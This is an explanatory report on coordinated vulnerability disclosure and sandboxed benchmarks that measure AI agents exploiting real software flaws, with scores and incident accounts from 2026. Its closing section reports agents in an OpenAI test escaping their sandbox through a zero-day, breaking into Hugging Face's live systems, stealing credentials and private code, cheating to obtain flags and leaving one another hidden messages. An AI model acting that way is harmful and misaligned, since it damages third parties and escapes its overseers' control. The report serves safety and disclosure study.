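# Responsible disclosure and sandboxed testing in research on AI exploitation of real software vulnerabilities

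## How software flaws are reported, and what AI exploitation research tests

Responsible disclosure and sandboxed testing are the two main safeguards in research on whether AI systems can attack real software. Responsible disclosure, which many now call coordinated disclosure, means telling a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and publishing it later, by agreement or at a deadline. Sandboxed testing means attacking an isolated copy of the program so that no live system is harmed. Disclosure practices are much older than the AI research that now relies on them.

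A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as the ability to run code on another person's machine. The maintainer is whoever is responsible for the software, whether a volunteer, a foundation or a commercial vendor.

### The life of one vulnerability

For about nine years, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, contained a vulnerability that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found the flaw, called Copy Fail, with the firm's AI-driven code analysis tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit*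 reports that the scan took about an hour. When Lee found it, Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because those who could fix it do not know of it or have not yet acted.

Lee reported it privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. A kernel developer explained in an Openwall mailing-list thread, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), that the team sorts incoming reports and brings in the developer responsible for the affected code. Someone in the thread asked whether Lee's report had included the exploit. Six weeks after the report, the same developer could not remember, since that was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

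The fix went into the mainline kernel, the version from which all others derive, on 1 April. Most people instead run a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which has to add the fix to its own kernel package before its users can install it. Copy Fail received its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 22 April. A week later Theori published the flaw with a working exploit, and CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity body, warned that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. Patches began to reach users the next day, The Record reported, though some systems stayed unprotected. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited ‘Copy Fail’ Linux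 kernel flaw enabling root takeover*. Civilian federal agencies had until 15 May to patch, according to Apostol's *CISA Warns of Severe CopyFail Linux Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026).

The release of a fix, the vulnerability's catalogue entry and the installation of the fix therefore have separate dates, and the installation date varies by machine. The time between the release of a fix and its installation by users is the patch gap. A publicly disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched is a one-day, and Copy Fail was clearly a one-day from 29 April on. Techzine wrote that the disclosure came before a fix was ready, but the same article dated the fix to 1 April. The first statement is true for people who use a distribution's kernel, and the second for people who build their own.

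The four weeks before 29 April are harder to classify, because the corrected code was already public and only the announcement was missing. Project Zero (2019), Google's vulnerability research team, says in its policy notes that a public source-code patch is usually equivalent to public disclosure, because attackers study patches to learn what they fix. The case of a second kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, supports this view. Its finder had agreed to an embargo until 12 May 2026, during which those told of the flaw would keep it private. On 7 May a developer who did not know about the embargo made a closely related flaw public after spotting it in a published code change. The finder then disclosed Dirty Frag early, before full patches were ready. The developer told iTnews that "anyone can read code commits" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

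Flaws can still become public before users can get a fix. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) described a flaw in the kernel's networking code that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had not yet fixed. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and the AI company Anthropic says it exploited the flaw to run commands with full administrator rights.

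### Who assigns a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each record identifies one vulnerability by a number and a description, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program authorises many organisations to assign the numbers, including software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams, and all of them must follow common rules. The current edition of these rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026.

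The authority whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor itself, has the right of first refusal on assigning a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, have another authority assign a number within a further 72 hours. A vendor therefore cannot keep a public flaw out of the catalogue by ignoring it. When a vendor is unwilling to request a number or cannot be reached, the finder can turn to MITRE, the American non-profit that assigns numbers as a last resort. Finders sometimes get a number from MITRE and pass it to the vendor before anything is public.

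This is why a number can exist before its record does. The finder, maintainer and distributors need a common label while they work in private, and they want the first public announcement to include it. Such a number has the status RESERVED. *Vulnerability Status*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), defines this as a number that an authority or researcher has set aside but whose details are still unpublished. The NVD leaves out reserved entries. Once an authority publishes the record, it normally appears in the database within an hour, according to the NVD, and details such as a severity score and a list of affected products may then be added.

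However, a flaw whose entry is marked RESERVED may already be public. In *The Rundown*, Jericho (2021) attributed many stale entries to researchers who obtained a number from MITRE and published the flaw without telling MITRE, which had largely stopped monitoring public sources. The 2026 rules require an authority to publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing a number it assigned. If someone else discloses the number, the rules only recommend that the authority publish the record within 72 hours.

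The publication date of a CVE record does not reliably show when a flaw became known or when users could protect themselves. Authorities should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, and the record must not be the first public disclosure, so another public account has to appear before it or with it. The CVE Program does not require its members to follow a particular disclosure policy, and the security community has disagreed for at least 25 years about when a finder should disclose a flaw.

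### Silence, publicity and coordination

In an October 2001 essay, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the open publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy". *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reports his argument that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming attackers. This is the best argument for non-disclosure, because publication informs attackers and defenders on the same day, but defenders still have to obtain, test and install a fix before the information helps them.

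Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, gave the fullest reply in his 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers cannot find the same flaws on their own and companies will spend money to fix flaws that nobody else knows about. He thought both assumptions false. Companies won't spend the money, he argued, because a vulnerability harms customers much more than the company that sold them the software, so the company treats it as a public relations problem and acts when the publicity gets bad. By his account, companies at first ignored private reports, then dismissed flaws as "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. They began to issue fixes only once researchers published everything, a practice called full disclosure.

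Schneier describes coordinated disclosure as a refinement that the threat of full disclosure made possible. The finder tells the maintainer about the flaw before publishing it, and the prospect of publication is nearly as effective as publication itself at getting the flaw fixed. The best justification for this practice is that it offers users a fix at about the time attackers learn of the flaw. An obvious weakness is that a maintainer can keep asking for more time.

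In July 2010, seven members of Google's security team addressed that weakness in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010). They wrote that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers often found the same flaws independently, which is known as rediscovery. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. After that, the finder would publish an analysis and any workaround, or do so sooner if attackers already seemed to know about the flaw. An update that September said the question was how long users should go without the knowledge they need to switch off a service or restrict access to it, and denied any wish to punish slow vendors. Google later moved to 90 days. A fixed period of this kind is called a disclosure deadline.

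The post contains no counts and acknowledges that there was no consensus on which policy keeps users safer. Google Project Zero has since reported that Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. This is the experience of one organization with firm views on disclosure, but it supports Schneier's second point, about companies' incentives. Much of the dispute depends on his first point, which is harder to test because attackers do not announce what they have found. If rediscovery is rare, a long silence does users little harm, but if it is common, every month of silence leaves them exposed to people who already know about the flaw.

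Evans and colleagues also objected to the name. They called "responsible" "emotionally loaded" because it casts any researcher who departs from the procedure as behaving improperly, even where leaving a flaw open for years is more irresponsible. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a page by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, calls the word too vague, since the goal should be to get a fix to users and informing the vendor may not achieve that. A second version of the page adds that the word draws attention to "good" and "bad" and away from the problem. In one version, responsible disclosure means that the finder sets the timetable, while coordinated disclosure means that the finder and vendor negotiate it. The other version treats the terms as synonyms, as most people do.

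Later guidance treats coordination as a process more than a rule. CERT/CC's guide for practitioners reduces it to two questions, which those involved keep asking until neither has a new answer: how to act on what they know, and who else needs to hear it. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. BSA, the software industry's trade association, says in its *Guiding Principles for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that no single approach fits every case.

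The Copy Fail disclosure went wrong at CERT/CC's second question, who else needs to know. The kernel team had a fix nine days after the report, but nobody had told the private mailing list that Linux distributions use to prepare their updates. Techzine considered that omission a much greater risk to users. Telling few people can be reasonable. Google Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen embargoes with many members lead to leaks and slower patches. That argument looks weak for Copy Fail, because the people left out were the ones who had to deliver the fix.

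### Finding, triggering and exploiting

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent in 91 lines of code for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs, along with a long prompt that included encouragement to try different approaches.

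Reports that an AI system has "hacked" something may refer to any of three tasks. Finding a vulnerability means identifying the faulty code and saying what is wrong with it. Triggering it means creating an input that makes the running program reach the fault, and often the only result is a crash. This input, called a proof of concept, shows that the vulnerability exists. Exploiting the vulnerability means using it to gain something, such as control of an account or the ability to run commands. Google Project Zero, which publishes proofs of concept for the flaws it reports, says that in almost all cases an attacker would need to do substantial further work to turn them into a usable attack.

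Loose terminology makes that distance hard to see. CERT/CC applies "proof of concept" to any concrete example of how to attack a flaw. Press reports used the term for Theori's Copy Fail program, which gave its user full control of the machine and was clearly an exploit. The AI achievement in those reports was finding the flaw.

Fang and colleagues tested finding and exploiting vulnerabilities separately. They gave GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Its average success rate across all attempts was 40 per cent. Without the descriptions, it identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one. The paper concludes that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but it failed to exploit four of the five it found, so the descriptions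 evidently helped with more than finding the vulnerabilities. These figures are a poor guide to current models, since Anthropic reports having exploited the kernel flaw, which The Hacker News rates as far more severe than most of the 2024 set. They do show that success rates depend heavily on the information the agent is given at the start.

### Where to test, which flaws to use, what to publish

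Researchers have to settle these three matters before they start the agent. Fang and colleagues ran every attack on a vulnerable version of the program in a sandbox, isolated from real systems, to avoid harming real users.

The researchers chose flaws from the CVE catalogue because earlier studies had mostly used "capture-the-flag" exercises, puzzles with a deliberately planted weakness. (The CVE rules forbid numbering flaws built in for teaching or research, so a CVE number is some assurance that a flaw comes from a real product.) They kept to open-source software because they had found closed products impossible to reproduce. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities dated from after the end of GPT-4's training data, which guards against one form of contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. Contamination can also occur when the answers are within the model's reach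 during the test, and this agent could search the web. The year in a CVE number may differ from the year of publication, because the rules let an authority use the year in which the number was reserved. CVE-2023-41334, one of the 15, was published in March 2024.

The paper names the vulnerabilities, describes the agent's design and reports its success rates. The researchers withheld the prompt from the public version but offered it on request.

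The choice of flaws strongly affects the other two. Researchers don't need to report a vulnerability that is already published, but the model may have seen its details in the training data. An unpublished vulnerability avoids that problem, but once an agent finds it, the researchers have a zero-day. They then have to inform the maintainer and go through the same steps that followed Lee's message of 23 March.

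## Building a sandboxed copy of a real vulnerability

In sandboxed reproduction, researchers build an isolated copy of a vulnerable program for an agent to attack. They first choose a version that still contains the flaw, rebuild it with the other software it needs, and confirm that they can trigger the flaw. They then place a secret where only a successful attack can reach it, and cut the copy off from outside networks. After the agent's attempt, they verify the result and reset the copy for the next run.

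### Getting an old flaw to run again

A CVE record identifies a vulnerability but often lacks the information needed to reproduce it. When Fang and colleagues assembled a set of 15 vulnerabilities in 2024, they had to drop flaws with vague records or unspecified dependencies (the other software a program needs). Some published containers (packages that bundle a program with its dependencies) no longer worked. The researchers also excluded closed-source software, reasoning that vendors usually patch it before the CVE record becomes public. This left 14 flaws from CVE records. They took the fifteenth from an academic paper on attacks that send simultaneous requests to a database, and recreated it on the online-shop platform WooCommerce.

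GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the flaws within five attempts with the CVE description and 7 per cent without it, but these rates apply only to flaws in open-source software that a small team could get running. The nine other language models and two open-source vulnerability scanners in the study exploited none of them. GPT-4's two failures with the description seem to have had little to do with how difficult the flaws were. The agent could not navigate one program's JavaScript menus, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with an English prompt.

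Choosing the version can also require testing, because public lists of affected versions are sometimes incomplete. In *CrossPloit* (2026), agents adapt a working proof of concept to an earlier version that the list leaves out. Each success is evidence that the flaw predates the listed versions.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is a much larger collection of copies. It contains 898 instances: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some experiments.

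The team avoided much of the guesswork by using sources that already had a proof of concept (an input that triggers the flaw) for most flaws. The main source for ordinary programs was OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for crashes in open-source software by fuzzing it, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. When a flaw had no proof of concept, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one and the researchers checked it by hand. Some kernel flaws came with a complete exploit, which the team reduced to an input that only triggered the flaw.

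OSS-Fuzz compiles its targets with sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program at its first memory error. Sanitizers help find flaws, but they also stop an attack before it can achieve anything, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt every target without them. The test version of V8 includes functions for reading files and running system commands, which would have let an agent take the secret without exploiting anything. The researchers removed these functions and, for the same reason, excluded programs designed to run scripts with access to files.

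The team found 403 V8 flaws with both a proof of concept and a known fix, then checked whether each could still be triggered. Google keeps the original inputs from its automated testing private, so for those reports the researchers recovered inputs from the tests that V8's developers had published with each fix. They then built the vulnerable version of V8 and ran the input on it. This check eliminated many candidates, and only 185 (46 per cent) made it into the benchmark. A set of reproducible flaws is a filtered sample, and there is no particular reason to expect the excluded flaws to be as easy or hard to exploit as the included ones.

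### Telling whether the attack worked

Fang and colleagues judged every attempt by hand, which is manageable for 15 flaws but would be hard to do for the 898 in ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym environment instead generates a random secret, called a flag as in capture-the-flag exercises, and stores it where the agent has no permission to read. To get the flag, the agent has to run code with privileges it should not have, so causing a crash does not count as success.

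The agent works in one container and attacks a target in another. It receives the program's source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept. By default it does not receive the fix, which would reveal the cause of the flaw. It can request a clean copy of the target at any time. A container shares its kernel with the machine it runs on, so for kernel flaws each connection gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a separate operating system.

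A proxy blocks the agent's internet access, except for downloads of standard software packages and the tools needed to build V8. This protects other people's systems and keeps the agent from looking up answers. Such barriers can fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an ExploitGym run.

Obtaining the secret proves that the agent broke in, but not how. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, obtained the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks and used the intended flaw in 120. In most of the other cases the researchers inspected, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the flaw it had been given could not be exploited and searched the program for another.

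ExploitGym therefore has a second check, in which an AI judge reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 runs. GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56 and wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated flaws in the other two. For most models the team used both judges and sent disagreements to a person, but Opus 4.6 was the only judge of its own runs and those of Mythos Preview. The figure of 157 may therefore be slightly too high. At the error rate in this small audit, the excess would be about five, which would not change the ranking.

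Comparing two builds of an application can show whether an exploit used the intended flaw, without relying on a judge. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replayed successful exploits against a vulnerable build and a patched build of the same application. If the effect appeared only on the vulnerable build, they attributed the exploit to the flaw the patch fixed. This is firmer evidence than a judge's reading of a transcript, but it requires a matching pair of builds for every flaw.

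Other verifiers check for an exact result. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task runs in an isolated virtual machine. An agent has to achieve one building block of an attack, such as reading a hidden value from kernel memory or writing a given value to a given place, rather than a full takeover. The values change from run to run, so an agent can't pass by repeating an old answer. The researchers tested their Linux verifiers on 108 cases, including deliberate attempts to cheat, and got the expected verdict in all 324 runs.

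For web applications, researchers usually check what the attack did to the site. Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 GPT-4 study helped develop CVE-Bench, which covers 40 flaws in 26 projects and uses eight standard attack goals, according to *CrossPloit*. All 40 flaws are critical-severity CVEs. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes two CVE-Bench settings: a one-day setting, in which the agent receives information about the vulnerability, and a zero-day setting, in which it must first find the flaw. Every flaw in the set is public, so these labels refer to what the agent is told. *Ulysses* (2026) packages web flaws in a similar way, each with the starting data needed to observe a successful attack, and reruns the agent's finished script to see whether it works again.

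Any check for whether an attack succeeded has to be inaccessible to the agent. In Liang, Qiu and colleagues' *AgentXploit* (2026), the attacking agent can send inputs to the target, but only a separate verifier can inspect the target's protected state and determine whether the attack succeeded.

Scoring an exploit by whether it obtains a secret also gives an all-or-nothing result. To measure partial progress, *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the exploitation of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 achievements, each with its own check inside the engine. All nine models in its first tests reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview went on to run code of its choice through 18 of the flaws, while the eight publicly available models almost never did, a difference that counting crashes would mostly have hidden.

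### The ExploitGym scores

In the main ExploitGym runs, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the target's standard defences switched off. The table shows how many of the 898 tasks each model solved. The last three columns break down the successes in the third column by type of target.

| Model | Obtained the secret | Used the intended flaw | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
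|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Mythos Preview ran with an extra file of instructions. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel the hardest of the three targets, partly because many of its flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control.

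The team ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled, under trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers. When the team switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task, and the filters stopped it before its first action in 88 per cent of cases. The 120 successes therefore measure the model's ability and are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could have obtained from it at the time.

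Low scores can also have causes other than lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The time limit greatly affected Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

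Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, because most have no known working exploit. All the runs in the study, including the six-hour ones, together solved 239 tasks, or 27 per cent. Newer models have since scored higher. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 42.4 per cent for its new model without production safeguards. The same page lists 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

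The improvement since May is probably too large to come from the test conditions alone, but small differences between these scores mean little. The scores come from OpenAI, which makes two of the four models, and the conditions of the runs may differ. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that includes leading foreign models for comparison, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 25 with two hours per task and 35 with six. The longer time limit raised its score by more than the gap between OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

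### Software that is hard to copy

KEX-bench shows that researchers can reproduce vulnerabilities in closed-source software, since half of its 40 flaws are in Windows. Jang and colleagues run the vulnerable Windows kernel in one virtual machine and inspect it from a second, which keeps working when the first crashes. The agent has no source code, so it uses a tool that reconstructs approximate code from the compiled program. The difficulty that led Fang and colleagues to exclude closed-source software is therefore practical, and a team with the right licences can overcome it.

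The licence also makes the work harder for others to repeat. Jang and colleagues may not redistribute the Windows images, so they publish scripts that let authorised users build the same machines locally. Anyone can check the method, but checking the results requires access to the right versions of Windows.

The strongest agent in the study, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and one of 20 Windows tasks without a proof of concept. With a proof of concept, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. The study can't establish whether secret source code protects Windows, because every Windows task required writing an exact value to an exact place in memory, which no Linux task did, and the tools differed too.

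Mobile apps are awkward to sandbox because much of what they do happens on a server. Zhang and colleagues chose 13 open-source Android apps, 12 of which have a server component, and hosted the servers themselves. The apps' licences all allow modified copies and security testing. Setup scripts fill each copy with accounts, files and messages so there is something to steal or alter. The agent explores this environment and submits one exploit, which the researchers replay on a clean simulated phone or against a clean server.

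The researchers also had to decide what would count as harm. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock a front door when its owner's phone arrives home, so another app that fakes the phone's location can unlock the door without crashing anything. The researchers wrote 495 hidden checks for such violations, which took about 30 hours per app. All 124 successful runs triggered checks written for the particular app, while general checks, such as whether the app had crashed, never detected anything. As a control, the researchers replayed exploits that did nothing, and no check triggered. A copy of an app is therefore of limited use for testing unless it includes realistic data and the researchers know what the app is supposed to prevent.

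Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money, are easier to copy. EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, runs them on a local blockchain. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures success by changes such as drained balances, and that researchers can replay an attack exactly.

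At the other extreme, some online services use software that runs only on the operator's machines. Outsiders cannot download the code for a bank's payment system or a commercial email service, and guessing at it would not reproduce the real system. Benchmark developers generally leave such services out. Liang and colleagues, who collected 72 flaws in 12 open-source AI-agent projects, accepted a flaw only if the vulnerable version could run without proprietary infrastructure. The operator of a closed service could build a faithful copy, but independent researchers would need the operator's cooperation. Published results from sandboxed copies therefore provide little evidence about some of the systems people depend on most.

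### From a copy to a live system

A successful attack on a copy shows that the agent can exploit the flaw in that version and configuration. A live system running the same version may still withstand the attack if it has defences that the researchers removed from the copy.

ExploitGym's developers can switch several common defences on or off, which allows a direct test of their effect. One of them, address space layout randomisation, places a program's code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker does not know which addresses to target. Another detects when an attack has overwritten a particular part of memory. V8 has its own sandbox, intended to stop damage in one area of memory from spreading, and the kernel tests can restrict which functions an ordinary user can reach.

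Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had already solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models solved none. The defences were least effective against Mythos Preview's attacks on V8, where 17 of 38 still worked. Of the model's 107 attacks on ordinary programs, 25 still worked.

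The lower numbers better reflect the risk to a well-maintained machine, and the higher ones the risk to systems without these defences. Even the lower numbers do not represent complete attacks on a browser, because the V8 tasks use the engine on its own. An attacker who gained control of V8 inside Chrome would still have to get past the browser's outer layer of isolation. However, the researchers did not rerun tasks that a model had failed with the defences off, and the model might have solved some of those on another attempt.

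Ordinary differences in configuration can defeat an attack too. Hacktron's *php2shell* describes an informal test in which a security company gave five models a working exploit for a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a production wiki. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM 5.3 got the exploit working locally but not on the production copy, even after more than 20 hours, and the other two did not complete the first step.

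Hacktron reports a similar gap outside the laboratory. Days after the flaws became public, many people were scanning for vulnerable servers, but there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation. The company attributes this partly to the need to adapt the attack to each target. It also mentions that stolen data is hard to make money from and that people who use the most capable models are vetted.

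Results from one type of software do not transfer reliably to another. David Brumley, who worked on ExploitBench, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that success against Chrome's engine might not carry over to web applications. The survey scores for GPT-5.6 Sol support his caution, although web applications were the easier target. The model scored 93 on CVE-Bench at the first attempt and 25 on ExploitGym in two hours.

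A perfect score on a fixed set can also overstate what a model will do with unfamiliar targets. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39.0 per cent on a new set of flaws from June to August 2026. The second figure counts only attacks that ended in running arbitrary code, so the two may not measure the same thing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested the model on real software and hardware without planted flaws or a predefined route of attack. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". Most of these scores were more than double those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

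Failure on a copy is weaker evidence than success, because an agent may run out of time, refuse the task or be unlucky. Claude Opus 5 refused in 42 per cent of its runs on the Android apps, despite having Anthropic's approval for security work. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 25 Linux tasks, with a proof of concept, it solved between eight and 13 tasks in each run, but 21 different tasks at least once. An attacker who keeps trying could therefore achieve considerably more than one would expect from a single run. Retrying is easier on a copy, however, because the agent can crash the target and ask for a new one, whereas repeated crashes of a live server may alert its operator.

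## Isolation, permission and the test failures of 2026

Researchers who set AI agents to attack sandboxed copies rarely ask anyone's permission. Their reasoning, which they often leave unstated, runs roughly as follows:

1. The target is a copy that nobody relies on.
2. The copy is isolated from other people's systems.
3. An attack on the copy therefore can't harm a third party.
4. Researchers need permission only from people whom their work could harm.
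5. So they need nobody's permission.

The claim about the copy is mostly sound for open-source software, because anyone may download and run it. But an agent can also attack the ordinary products that a sandbox depends on, such as the service that supplies the agent with software packages, and these products have their own flaws, vendors and customers. The claim about isolation proved much weaker in 2026, when agents from several laboratories reached real systems during tests.

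### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that it had turned off the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, software from JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network.

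According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory on 8 July and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran commands on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, collected production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster.

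Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets. All five appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. Agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used credentials leaked online to enter four accounts on other services. Axios' *Scoop* reports that they reached a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal said that its own platform was unaffected and that the customer had left the system open.

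Hugging Face took the intrusion for an attempt to steal the test's answers, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that most of the agents had already obtained the secret they needed by cheating. Some had then read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, and believed that the secret alone would not be enough. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days for this reason. They had nothing to gain, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check.

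Tasks that may have been impossible seem to have made this worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages inside Artifactory. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among those 198.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 16 July, it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous agent system running an unknown model. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines.

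OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on the company's network. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

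That first post called the test environment "highly isolated" and said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report cast doubt on both statements. Agents had been getting onto the internet through Artifactory since 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, responders following up another alert found an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and probe the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

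By 5 July, agents had taken over Artifactory so thoroughly that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents escaped again a day later. OpenAI had evidence against its claim of isolation more than six weeks before any agents touched Hugging Face's production systems, although the people who saw the early signs were not the people in charge of incident response.

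### A zero-day in the sandbox

The test was supposed to use vulnerabilities that were already public, but it left OpenAI with several zero-days in a product that other companies use. OpenAI reported one to JFrog on 6 July and by 21 July had reported the flaw behind the later escape.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), dated 27 July, says the company had released a fix for all customers, though those who ran Artifactory themselves still had to install it. Willison (2026) counted eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in the release notes. Coordinated disclosure largely worked well once OpenAI's staff knew about the flaws.

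The agents began exploiting the flaw on 26 June, ten days before OpenAI reported it on 6 July. Unless someone reads a test's records promptly, researchers can have a zero-day without knowing it, and the maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. JFrog also says OpenAI was running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. If that event was the alert of 5 July, the patches protected it only briefly, because the agents soon found a different flaw.

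### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations.

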